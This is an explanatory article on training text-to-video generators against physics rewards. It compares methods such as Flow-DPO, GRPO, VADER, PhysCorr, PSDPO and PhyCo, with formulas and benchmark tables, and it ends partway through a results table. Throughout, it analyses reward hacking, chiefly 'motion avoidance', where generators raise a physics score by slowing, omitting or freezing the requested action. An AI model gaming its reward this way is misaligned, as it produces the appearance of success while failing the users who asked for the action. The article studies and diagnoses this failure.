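# Physics rewards for video generators: methods, reported gains and signs of motion avoidance

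## How a video generator is trained against a physics reward

Text-to-video models are neural networks that generate a short clip from a written description. Image-to-video models also take a still picture, which usually becomes the first frame. Both can now produce footage that looks real at a glance, but they still make obvious physical mistakes, such as a dropped ball that hangs in the air or bounces above the height it was dropped from. Since late 2024, researchers have tried to reduce these mistakes by post-training, which means training an already trained generator further to change its behaviour. Much of this work uses a physics reward, a number that a program computes from a generated video and that should rise as the motion becomes more physically correct. The reward can also rise without the motion becoming more correct, and how easily this happens depends on the reward and on how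 the generator learns from it.

### From noise to a clip

Most current generators work on a compressed version of the video. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training, describes the usual design. An encoder shrinks the clip in space and time into a grid of numbers called the latent. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes the latent together with the text prompt, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. Wan and HunyuanVideo, two families of generators that recur in physics-reward research, both follow this design.

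Pretraining teaches the transformer to undo noise. Take the latent of a real clip, $x_0$, and a grid of random Gaussian noise, $x_1$, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean clip and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The path between the two is a straight line, so the velocity along it is simply $x_1 - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict that velocity:

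$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2 .$$

This recipe is rectified flow, the common form of flow matching. Older diffusion models use a different mixing schedule and predict the noise instead of the velocity. The two methods are closely related, and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the sampling steps of both in a single form.

To make a new clip, the sampler starts with random noise at $t=1$ and moves to $t=0$ in some tens of small steps, evaluating the network at each one. In the standard design, it generates all frames together. No step computes a force or calculates an object's next position from its previous one.

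The loss has no term for gravity, mass or contact. It averages squared error over every number in the latent, and a small ball takes up few of them, so a wrong bounce adds little next to errors in grass, faces and lighting. The loss also applies only to noised copies of real clips. Pretraining never runs the model from pure noise to a finished video and grades the result, so the loss never penalises a ball that floats in a generated clip. A model that matched the distribution of real footage exactly would also get the physics right. Real models fall short of that, and Li and colleagues note that pretrained generators often favour static scenes or very small movements, because limited motion lowers the risk of visible errors.

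Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss and changes only the clips, which are now chosen examples of good behaviour. A reward changes the goal itself. In its general form the goal is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x_0, c)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward of a finished clip, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original generator, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from that copy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Researchers pursue this goal, or something close to it, by three routes.

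### Preference pairs: DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of clips for the same prompt, a preferred clip $x^w$ and a rejected clip $x^l$, and needs no reward model in the training loop. A physics reward can supply the pairs in advance by ranking several clips for each prompt. The pairs can also come from human raters or from a rule that real footage is preferred to generated footage.

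In a language model, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the frozen reference. A diffusion model offers no such probability directly, since many denoising paths can end in the same clip. Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation, gets around this by minimising an upper bound on the loss over the whole path, and then approximates the probability of each step by an ordinary denoising error; *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out the derivation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, carried the method over to flow-based video models as Flow-DPO. Let $\Delta(x)$ stand for how much worse the trained model predicts the velocity for a clip than the reference does:

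$$\Delta(x) = \|v - v_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 - \|v - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2 .$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\Big(\!-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l)\big]\Big),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. At the start the two models are identical, both $\Delta$ terms are zero, and the loss equals $\log 2$. It falls as the trained model becomes better than the reference at denoising the preferred clip, or worse at denoising the rejected one. Only the difference counts, so the loss can fall even while the model gets worse at both. Liu and colleagues did find that excessive Flow-DPO training badly damaged video quality, and they limited the damage by training small add-on matrices (LoRA) in place of the full network.

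In Liu and colleagues' derivation, $\beta$ is multiplied by $(1-t)^2$, which loosens the tie to the reference at high noise. They compared this version with a constant $\beta$, using their own AI judge, VideoReward, both to label the training pairs and to score the results. On one prompt set, the derived version beat the original generator on motion quality in 91% of comparisons, but on agreement with the prompt in only 28%. With a constant $\beta$, the figures were 81% and 68%. Liu and colleagues classify the first result as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. The result is also an early warning for physics rewards, because the clips scored higher on motion while matching their prompts less well.

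### Groups of samples: GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) was first developed for training language models. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to flow-based image generators, and Xue and colleagues applied it to both image and video generators. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

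For each prompt the current model generates a group of $G$ clips, and the reward function scores each finished clip. The advantage of clip $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Suppose four clips of a falling ball earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. This follows the definition in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of clips, $G$. Dividing by $G-1$ would bring all four advantages a little closer to zero. Training then makes the denoising steps behind the last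 two clips more likely and those behind the first two less likely.

To do that, GRPO treats each denoising step as an action and compares its probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that generated the clip:

$$\rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)} .$$

The objective to maximise is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\min\!\Big(\rho_t^i \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

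Here $T$ is the number of denoising steps and $\pi$ is the model, treated as a policy. Clipping removes any further gain once a step's probability has moved by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in the rewarded direction, which keeps each update small.

The advantage does not depend on the absolute level of the reward, so scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give exactly the same four advantages. If every clip in the group shows the ball sinking through the table, training still pushes the model towards the least bad one. All the steps that generate a clip also share its final score, so early steps, which fix the overall layout and movement, get the same credit as late steps, which sharpen texture. Several of the follow-up methods that Liu, He and Li review are designed to divide that credit more finely.

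Flow models normally sample by solving an ordinary differential equation, $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$, in which each $x_t$ leads to exactly one next state. The Flow-GRPO team gives two reasons why this fails for reinforcement learning. The first is that the ratio $\rho_t$ needs the probability of a step, which takes a lot of computation when the dynamics are deterministic. The second and more important reason is that reinforcement learning has to try alternatives, and here only the starting noise provides variety. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) points out that a stochastic sampler also draws randomness from every step.

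Flow-GRPO therefore swaps the ordinary equation for a stochastic one, with the update

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\tfrac{t}{1-t}} .$$

The term $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the starting noise. Because $\Delta t$ is negative during generation, the correction removes a little of that estimated noise, and the last term replaces it with fresh noise $\varepsilon$. In the continuous limit, the mixture at each noise level has the same distribution as under the original sampler. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian with known mean and variance, so a short formula gives its probability.

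The constant $a$ needs tuning. When the Flow-GRPO team trained an image model to render text, $a = 0.1$ slowed learning, 0.7 worked well, 1.0 gave no further improvement, and much larger values ruined the images and drove the reward to zero. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes a later method that avoids the stochastic conversion.

For video, Xue and colleagues also required all clips in a group to start from the same noise. When each clip had its own starting noise, training became unstable and led to reward hacking. With shared noise, the clips differ only because of the random steps in sampling. If the sampler were deterministic, the clips would be identical and there would be nothing to compare.

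The two teams disagree about whether the KL term matters. In Flow-GRPO's image experiments, a model trained to place and count objects reached the same 95% accuracy with and without the term, but one measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. Xue and colleagues saw minimal difference and dropped the term by default. Neither result shows whether the term is needed with a physics reward, which might damage the motion rather than the look of single frames.

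### Reward backpropagation

GRPO uses the reward as a bare number. If the reward function is differentiable, it also yields a direction: how each pixel of the clip would have to change for the score to rise. Reward backpropagation passes that gradient back through the decoder and the sampling steps to the generator's weights. Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024), in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, applied it to video in a method called VADER:

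$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, g, \qquad g = \sum_{t} J_t^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_t} r(x_0, c).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights. At each sampling step, $\nabla_{x_t} r$ measures how the reward changes with the half-finished clip $x_t$, and the matrix $J_t$ measures how $x_t$ changes with the weights. The advantage of backpropagation is that it gives feedback for every location in every frame, whereas a policy-gradient method such as GRPO gets one number per clip. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared VADER with DDPO, an earlier policy-gradient method, and found that VADER's lead after 100 optimisation steps grew with video resolution.

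Sending the reward gradient back through the denoising steps takes memory, because the computer must store the intermediate results of every step the gradient crosses. To reduce this, VADER sends the gradient through only the last denoising step, decodes a random subset of frames, and trains LoRA matrices. Other methods shorten the gradient's path differently. According to *DOLLAR* (2024), ReFL scores a one-step guess of the clean output, DRaFT-K sends the gradient through the last $K$ steps, and T2V-Turbo works on a generator that needs only one step.

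Backpropagating a reward into the generator requires a usable derivative at every step from pixels to score. Neural networks that estimate depth or motion provide one. Many physics simulators and judges that reply in words do not, so those rewards need GRPO or DPO. The gradient also pushes the generator towards whatever raises the score most readily, including videos that exploit the reward network's errors. The paper that introduced VideoReward reports cases where human viewers see a marked drop in quality but VideoReward still gives high scores, and it attributes them to the reward model being differentiable.

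A video generator can learn to change what a scene contains to increase its reward. In one demonstration, VADER used an object detector as the reward to train a model to stop showing books, and other objects appeared in their place. That change was intended, but a reward for correct motion could unintentionally teach a generator to remove objects whose motion is hard to generate correctly.

### The measuring instruments

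Any of these methods needs something to turn a video into a number, and physics rewards draw on a small set of instruments.

- **Optical flow** estimates how far each pixel's content moves between two frames. If a ball moves down by 4, 6 and then 8 pixels in successive frames, its speed is rising steadily, as it should in free fall seen side-on by a fixed camera. A moving camera also produces flow, even when every object stands still.
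- **Depth estimation** assigns each pixel a distance from the camera. Flow alone misses much of the motion towards or away from the viewer. Estimates from a single camera are often only relative, so they may give the order of distances without giving metres.
- **Object masks** mark which pixels belong to an object in each frame. The centre of the mask traces a path, and its area shows whether the object shrinks, splits or vanishes.
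- **Point tracks** follow chosen spots on an object through the whole clip. They suit questions about long movements, where errors in frame-to-frame flow would add up.
- **AI judges** are vision-language models that score a video's physical plausibility. They cover glass, smoke and gymnastics, for which nobody has a simple formula.

All five are estimates, and the first four usually come from networks trained on real or simulated scenes. A generated cup that melts into a hand may be unlike anything in that training data. AI judges also pick up the habits of whoever labelled their examples. VideoReward was trained on 182,000 human comparisons of video pairs. On its developers' own benchmark, its motion-quality judgments matched people's in 75% of the cases where people had a preference, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

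An instrument's measurements can be used in two kinds of reward. A reference-based reward compares the generated clip with a real or simulated video of the same scene. It can penalize a ball for landing too far to the right, but it needs a matching video for every training scene and may penalize a different outcome that is equally possible. A reference-free reward uses only the generated clip, so it works for any prompt. However, a clip in which nothing moves trivially satisfies many physical rules, because objects at rest do not pass through each other, gain speed from nowhere or bounce too high.

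### Three tests

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests video generators on everyday actions, mostly sports and handling objects. Bansal and colleagues wrote 3,940 prompts for 197 actions with the help of a language model. Human raters give each clip two marks from 1 to 5. Semantic adherence measures whether the clip shows what the prompt describes. Physical commonsense measures whether the events obey ordinary physics, and raters give this mark without seeing the prompt. The main result, joint performance, is the share of clips that score at least 4 on both. When the test came out in March 2025, the best generator, Wan2.1-14B, scored 32.6% overall and 22% on a subset of 60 hard actions. Bansal and colleagues also trained an automatic judge that can stand in for the raters, so it is important to check whether a reported score comes from people or from a model.

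Physics-IQ is reference-based. For Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, the authors filmed 66 scenarios, such as a domino chain with a rubber duck in its way, from three angles and in two takes each, which makes 396 videos of eight seconds. The generator receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them, and must continue for five. Three of the four measures mark the pixels where something moves and compute intersection over union (IoU), the overlap with the real motion divided by the total area of both:

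$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\mathrm{real}} \cap M_{\mathrm{gen}}|}{|M_{\mathrm{real}} \cup M_{\mathrm{gen}}|} .$$

Three of the test's four measures score how much the real and generated motion overlap. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. One measure compares where motion occurs, one where and when, and one where and how much. The fourth is the mean squared difference between pixels. The final score is scaled so that the agreement between two real takes of the same scenario equals 100%, and the best model in January 2025 reached 29.5%. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) has since revised the test, refining 57.6% of the samples.

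The overlap measures give a still clip a score of zero, because without generated motion there is no intersection. Pixel error penalizes such a clip far less. For example, a dark ball in the wrong place on a plain wall causes error both where it is and where it should be, while a missing ball causes error only where it should be. Leaving the ball out therefore produces half as much error as getting its path wrong.

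Dynamic Degree is a metric in VBench, a suite of automatic tests for video generators. It uses optical flow to measure how much motion a model's clips contain, but it doesn't measure whether the motion is correct. A shaking camera can raise the score. A lower score after training may mean that the model has stopped producing useless jitter, or that it has stopped generating the action.

### Motion avoidance

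Motion avoidance is a form of reward hacking in which the video slows, simplifies or omits the difficult motion. Juggling, for example, is hard to generate. Bansal and colleagues show a juggling clip from OpenAI's Sora in which raters objected that the number of objects in the air did not stay constant and that the objects did not follow a parabola. A generator asked for a juggler can avoid both objections by showing someone standing and holding the balls, which breaks no law of physics but omits the juggling.

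GRPO would reinforce motion avoidance. Suppose a prompt asks for a person juggling, and the reward is a 1-to-5 score for physical commonsense. In a group of four clips, three attempt the juggling, lose a ball and score 2 each. The fourth shows the person holding the balls and scores 5. The advantages are about −0.58 for each attempt and +1.73 for the clip that avoids the task. DPO would also favour that clip if the same score picked the winner of each pair. The pretrained model already tends to generate small movements, so such clips are likely to appear in the sample.

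Human preferences can also push a generator towards less motion. Li and colleagues report that annotators of ordinary DPO data tended to favour slow-motion clips without artefacts when the two clips in a pair differed greatly in amount of motion.

A reward can catch the substitution only if it takes the prompt into account. VideoPhy-2's joint score catches it because the clip of the person holding the balls fails on semantic adherence, which the physical commonsense score alone does not measure. VideoReward computes its motion-quality score from the video before the prompt enters the calculation, to keep the text from influencing the judgement of the picture. Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on VideoReward's visual and motion scores and left out its text-alignment score, which they found unstable. Motion quality rose from 1.37 to 3.85, a gain of 181%, as measured by VideoReward itself.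 Human artists also preferred the trained model's clips in a comparison on 200 prompts, which is stronger evidence because they had no role in the training. Neither result measures how much the clips moved before and after training. A study needs to report a measure of motion, such as Dynamic Degree, along with results from a held-out evaluator, meaning a test or judge with no role in the reward, that checks whether the requested action took place.

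## Rewards from AI judges: early AI feedback, PhysCorr and PSDPO

An AI judge is the easiest physics reward to apply to new prompts because it doesn't need a matching real video or a formula for the event, but its usefulness depends on how often its judgments are correct.

### An accept-or-reject verdict

In December 2024, Furuta, Zen and colleagues published an early comparison of AI feedback with older rewards, *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*. They trained their own 3-billion-parameter diffusion model on Something-Something-V2, a collection of short clips in which people do simple things with everyday objects. The model starts from a first frame and a line of text. The prompts cover five kinds of difficult movement: taking an object out of a container or out of view, handling several objects, deforming soft ones, moving something in a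 stated direction, and making something fall. They used 120 prompts for training and held out 40. The model generated 128 clips for each training prompt, about 15,000 in all.

The early AI-feedback study compared five rewards. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text, and HPSv2 and PickScore predict which images people will prefer. All three score single frames. The optical-flow reward averages the largest 5% of the movements between frames, so it rewards motion even when the motion is wrong. For AI feedback, Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the prompt and the clip, then accepts or rejects the clip. To be accepted, a clip must be coherent, physically accurate and free of inconsistencies, and must complete the task in the prompt.

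Furuta and colleagues paired each reward with two training methods, DPO and reward-weighted regression (RWR). RWR multiplies the ordinary denoising loss by the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RWR}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\,\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise added to the clip and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of it. If an accepted clip counts as 1 and a rejected clip as 0, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the accepted clips. Unlike DPO, it never pushes the model away from a bad clip. As a control, they also fine-tuned the model on its own clips without any reward.

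The table gives the share of clips that each evaluator accepted. The last column covers only the 40 held-out prompts.

| Training | Gemini | GPT-4o | People | People, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 44.5% | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuning, no reward | 53.8% | 45.5% | 21.1% | 13.4% |
| Optical flow, RWR | 55.9% | 44.8% | 24.1% | 10.0% |
| Optical flow, DPO | 54.1% | 45.3% | 26.2% | 24.1% |
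| AI feedback, RWR | 56.4% | 46.8% | 31.1% | 23.4% |
| AI feedback, DPO | 56.2% | 46.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

The human column is the best evidence here, because people played no part in the reward, and it also shows the largest gain from AI feedback. Training on Gemini's verdicts with DPO raised Gemini's acceptance rate by 3.5 points and the human acceptance rate by 14.7. With reward hacking, one would expect the score used for training to rise most.

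Under the same instructions, Gemini accepted more than half of the untrained model's clips, while people accepted fewer than a fifth. If both rated the same clips, at least a third of all clips were accepted by Gemini but rejected by people, and training reinforced clips like these too. The rates are averages over the top eight of 32 clips per prompt, so they are probably higher than a user would see from a single attempt.

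With RWR, the optical-flow reward, which favors more motion, cut human acceptance on held-out prompts from 18.1% to 10.0%. Across the twelve versions of the model, average human acceptance correlated with average Gemini acceptance at 0.746, and only weakly with the other rewards. Because this correlation is between averages, it doesn't measure how often Gemini is right about a single clip. As DPO training on HPSv2, an image-preference reward, went on, the HPSv2 score rose while the share of clips that the AI judge accepted fell.

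Gemini's instructions guard against motion avoidance, since a clip in which nothing happens does not complete the task. This seems to work on untrained models. Furuta and colleagues tested three open generators whose clips looked photorealistic but were often static, and Gemini accepted only 4.2% of the clips from VideoCrafter and 10.8% each from CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.1-1.3B. They had seen no sign of improvement from training open models, which they attribute to the models' weakness at generating dynamic scenes, so they built their own generator. A reward can only select among clips that the generator already produces, so if none of the 128 attempts shows the pen leaving the box, Gemini's feedback cannot be used to train the model to produce that motion.

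### A judge combined with a similarity score

Wang, Wang and Li (2025), in *PhysCorr*, replaced the general-purpose judge with a small model built for physics, and added a second score that involves no judgement at all. The first component measures whether objects keep their appearance. DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content, processes every frame. The score is the average cosine similarity between the lists $\phi_t$ for neighbouring frames:

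$$s_{\mathrm{subj}} = \frac{\cos(\phi_1,\phi_2)+\cos(\phi_2,\phi_3)+\cdots+\cos(\phi_{F-1},\phi_F)}{F-1},$$

where $F$ is the number of frames. Wang and colleagues then subtract the dataset's mean from this number and divide by its standard deviation.

The second component tests mechanics by question and answer. The language model Qwen2.5 reads the prompt and writes two questions about the mechanics of the scene, an easier one and a harder one. A video model then answers them from the clip. A wrong answer to the easier question gives $s_{\mathrm{mech}} = 0$ and ends the test. A right answer followed by a wrong one gives 0.5, and two right answers give 1. To reduce computation, Wang and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter video model into a 0.5-billion-parameter one, which kept 98% of the larger model's accuracy and ran 8.9 times faster.

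The reward, which they call the PhyScore, is a weighted sum:

$$s_{\mathrm{phy}} = \sigma(\lambda)\,s_{\mathrm{subj}} + \big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\,s_{\mathrm{mech}} .$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the two weights between 0 and 1. Training sets $\lambda$ by fitting the sum to human plausibility scores for ten clips from each of 300 prompts. The paper does not give the fitted value of $\lambda$.

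A frozen video gets the highest possible similarity score because its frames are identical, so every cosine equals 1. How much this matters depends on the weights and the spread of the data. As an invented example, suppose the dataset's average similarity is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and both weights are one half. A frozen clip that fails the first question gets $0.5 \times 1.67 + 0 = 0.83$, while a clip with average similarity that passes both questions gets only $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$. A fast action clip with a similarity of 0.92 has a standardised score of −1, so its total is zero even if it passes both questions. Fitting to human scores may have moved the weight towards the mechanics questions. But the mechanics score has only three possible values, so clips of the same prompt will often tie on it, and then the clip whose frames change least gets the higher total.

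Wang and colleagues then turned the scores into preference pairs. For each of 36 physically difficult prompts and 72 random ones, they generated four clips and paired the highest-scoring clip with the lowest, which gave only 108 pairs. They trained for 2,000 steps with a batch size of four, or about 74 passes over the pairs if four is the total batch size.

The training loss is DPO with a weight on each pair:

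$$w = \left(\frac{\beta}{\hat p(s^+)\,\hat p(s^-)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the PhyScores of the winner and loser, $\hat p$ is how common a score is among all generated clips, and $\beta$ here is a scaling constant. With $\alpha = 1$, a pair whose two scores are each half as common gets four times the weight. Wang and colleagues describe this as giving priority to pairs with a wide gap in score. The formula contains no gap, though. It favours rare scores, which often lie at the extremes but need not lie far apart.

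The researchers applied the method to VideoCrafter2 and Wan2.1-14B and measured the results on VBench and VBench-2.0, a later suite that includes physics tests.

| Measure | VideoCrafter2 | Wan2.1-14B |
|---|---|---|
| VBench overall | 65.98 → 66.03 | 74.00 → 74.19 |
| VBench Subject Consistency | 96.85 → 97.14 | 95.92 → 96.79 |
| VBench Dynamic Degree | 42.50 → 41.67 | 94.35 → 94.80 |
| VBench-2.0 Mechanics | 65.63 → 67.13 | 60.87 → 62.59 |
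| VBench-2.0 Motion Rationality | 17.24 → 22.41 | 21.43 → 24.46 |

The gains are small. The 30% improvement in Motion Rationality that the paper reports for VideoCrafter2 is a rise of 5.2 points from a low base. The rise in Subject Consistency is weak evidence because that measure is nearly the same as the reward, which also compares image features between frames. Wang and colleagues compared each trained generator only with its own starting point, and they did not report human ratings of the results or the spread over repeated runs.

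Dynamic Degree shows no clear sign of motion avoidance. It fell by 0.83 on VideoCrafter2 and rose by 0.45 on Wan2.1. Wang and colleagues also trained VideoCrafter2 without the mechanics questions, leaving frame similarity as the only reward, and Dynamic Degree barely changed, from 42.50 to 42.46. Although the similarity term favours still clips in principle, a light round of DPO on 108 pairs did not push the generator far towards them, but longer training might.

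### When the more physical clip shows the wrong event

In *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the more physically plausible clip in a preference pair matches its prompt less well than the other clip. Their method, PSDPO (physical and semantic DPO), changes the DPO loss to account for these conflicts.

Wan-1.3B, fine-tuned on 10,000 captioned clips of 17 kinds of physical event, generated two clips per caption. An AI judge picked the more physically plausible clip, and a separate model, ViCLIP, scored how closely each clip matched its caption. In 51.5% of the pairs, the clip the judge picked had the lower caption score. For a prompt describing a slice of lemon sinking into liquid, the judge picked a clip that shows the sinking and the rising bubbles, but with a whole lemon.

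The 51.5% conflict rate does not support Meng and colleagues' description of this conflict as a systematic tendency. If the physics verdict and the caption score were unrelated, about half of all pairs would conflict by chance. Many of the conflicts may also be tiny differences within ViCLIP's error. Winning on physics is almost no guide to whether a clip matches its caption, so the caption is worth checking separately.

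PSDPO makes the check by weighting pairs. Let $\Delta S$ be the winner's caption score minus the loser's. The ordinary DPO loss for the pair is multiplied by

$$W(\Delta S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \Delta S \ge 0,\\ \exp(\Delta S/\tau) & \Delta S < 0. \end{cases}$$

With the chosen value $\tau = 0.02$, a winner that trails by 0.02 keeps 37% of its weight, one that trails by 0.05 keeps 8%, and one that trails by 0.10 keeps less than 1%. A very small $\tau$ would discard every conflicting pair, and a very large one would restore ordinary DPO. Training uses only the pairs that agree for the first 1,000 of 3,000 steps, then adds the conflicting pairs at their reduced weight. Meng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total drift from conflicting pairs, and this delay lowers the limit by a third. They count every gradient from a conflicting pair as drift, so the proof does not show that those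 gradients harm the match with the prompt.

The judge first uses a language model to predict the expected motion from the caption alone. Crushing, for example, should produce large movement and unstable depth, while sleeping should produce little of either. The judge then measures the clips using optical flow and a depth network. If the caption implies motion and the average flow is below 0.005, the clip counts as a static image and loses automatically. Otherwise, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL looks for visible violations such as floating objects, and the measurements decide close cases. The flow test is meant to prevent motion avoidance, but it catches only clips that are almost completely still.

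The judge was much better at comparing two clips than at scoring them separately. On 1,000 pairs that people had also judged, Qwen3-VL agreed with the human verdict 66.5% of the time when it saw both clips together, but only 15.1% when it scored each clip separately. Adding the flow and depth measurements raised these figures to 75.5% and 18.1%. The separate-scoring figures are probably far below 50% because of ties, since Meng and colleagues note that separate ratings cluster in the middle of the scale. The judge's weakness at separate scoring affects the choice of training method, because DPO can use side-by-side verdicts directly, while GRPO normally needs a score for each clip.

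The results separate the contribution of each step. Semantic adherence and physical commonsense are average marks on VideoPhy-2's five-point scale.

| Training | VBench semantic score | Semantic adherence | Physical commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.65 | 3.073 | 3.675 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.51 | 3.063 | 3.743 |
| + ordinary DPO | 77.01 | 3.073 | 3.755 |
| + PSDPO, one stage | 77.08 | 3.083 | 3.766 |
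| + PSDPO, two stages | 78.25 | 3.130 | 3.775 |

Physical commonsense rose by 0.100 in total, with 0.068 of that coming from supervised fine-tuning. The harm that PSDPO is meant to prevent was small. Ordinary DPO scored half a point lower than fine-tuning on VBench's semantic score but still scored higher than the untrained model, and it did not lower semantic adherence on VideoPhy-2. The two-stage version is the best on every measure in the table, by small margins.

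In a test of different values of $\tau$, a value of 0.10 scored 73.61 on VBench's semantic measure. It should have behaved like something between $\tau = 0.02$, which scored 77.08, and ordinary DPO, which scored 77.01. Either the weighting has an effect the theory does not describe, or scores vary between runs by more than the reported improvements.

On VideoPhy-2's hard actions, the share of clips that both match the prompt and obey physics doubled from 3.9% to 7.8%. Across all actions, it rose from 23.4% to 25.8%, while ProPhy, another physics method on the same generator, reached 26.5%. Meng and colleagues report VBench's summary scores but no separate Dynamic Degree score, so their results don't show whether the amount of motion changed.

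The PSDPO paper criticises PhysCorr and RDPO, a method that uses real footage to build its pairs, for treating all pairs as equally valid. This is not quite right for PhysCorr, which weights its pairs by the rarity of their physics scores, though not by meaning. The paper reports no test of PSDPO against either method, so it supports its claim of improving on them only by argument.

### Backpropagating a yes or no

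A judge that answers in words normally supplies a verdict without a gradient. Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCo*, got around this by using the numbers behind the answer. Before a language model outputs a word, it assigns a score, called a logit, to every candidate. For question $i$, let $\zeta_+^{(i)}$ be the logit of the correct answer, "yes" or "no", and $\zeta_-^{(i)}$ that of the wrong one. The loss is

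$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VLM}} = -\sum_i \log\sigma\big(\zeta_+^{(i)} - \zeta_-^{(i)}\big).$$

This is differentiable, so its gradient can pass back through the judge, the video decoder and ten denoising steps to the generator.

PhyCo's user specifies the physics, so the correct answers to the judge's questions are known. The generator, Cosmos-Predict2-2B, receives a map of the first frame marked with friction, bounciness, softness and applied force. Narayanan and colleagues first trained the add-on layers that read this map, using more than 100,000 simulated clips. They also fine-tuned a small judge on simulated clips until it answered about 85% of questions correctly. A typical question is whether the object moves in the intended direction of the force, which they test by drawing a blue wedge on the video and asking whether the motion stays inside it. A ball that never moves would fail, so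 this reward is harder to earn with a motionless video than a reward based on a general question about plausibility.

The original generator scored 27.7 on Physics-IQ, which was not used in the reward. Supervised training with the property maps raised the score to 35.3, and the judge's gradient raised it to 36.3. The judge stage helped more on simulated scenes, where the average error in the direction of motion fell from 38 to 23 degrees. However, that measurement is not independent, because it was made by a fine-tuned copy of the same kind of vision-language model as the judge. The study's human evaluations compared PhyCo with other generators, so they do not isolate the judge's contribution.

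One comparison in PhyCo's Physics-IQ results bears directly on motion avoidance. The test uses five-second videos of 120 frames, but PhyCo trained on clips of 57. The model scored 36.3 when it generated all 120 frames and 43.6 when it generated 57 and repeated the last one until the end, so more than half of the higher-scoring video was a still picture. Part of the explanation is surely that the model deteriorates beyond the length it trained on, and some real events end within two seconds anyway. Still, no motion scored higher than flawed motion, even though three of the test's four measures give an entirely still clip zero.

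### Several methods on the same generators

The gains in these studies cannot be ranked because each study started from a different model. *PhysOPSD* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by re-implementing three earlier methods on the same two generators, UniVideo and OmniWeaving. The first method, PhyT2V, repeatedly rewrites the prompt without changing the generator. The second is supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 clips of physical events. The third, PhysHPO, is preference training that compares 21,000 real videos with the model's own output.

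Their own method, PhysOPSD, uses no reward. A coding agent writes a physics simulation of a scene and renders it as a rough video. One copy of the generator receives this rendering along with the prompt. A second copy receives only the prompt and is trained to match the first copy's predictions at each denoising step.

The table below shows the results on UniVideo. The middle columns give the share of clips that scored at least 4 on VideoPhy-2, and the last column gives the overall score on PhyGround, a benchmark organised by physical law.

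| Method | Physical commonsense | Semantic adherence | Both | PhyGround |
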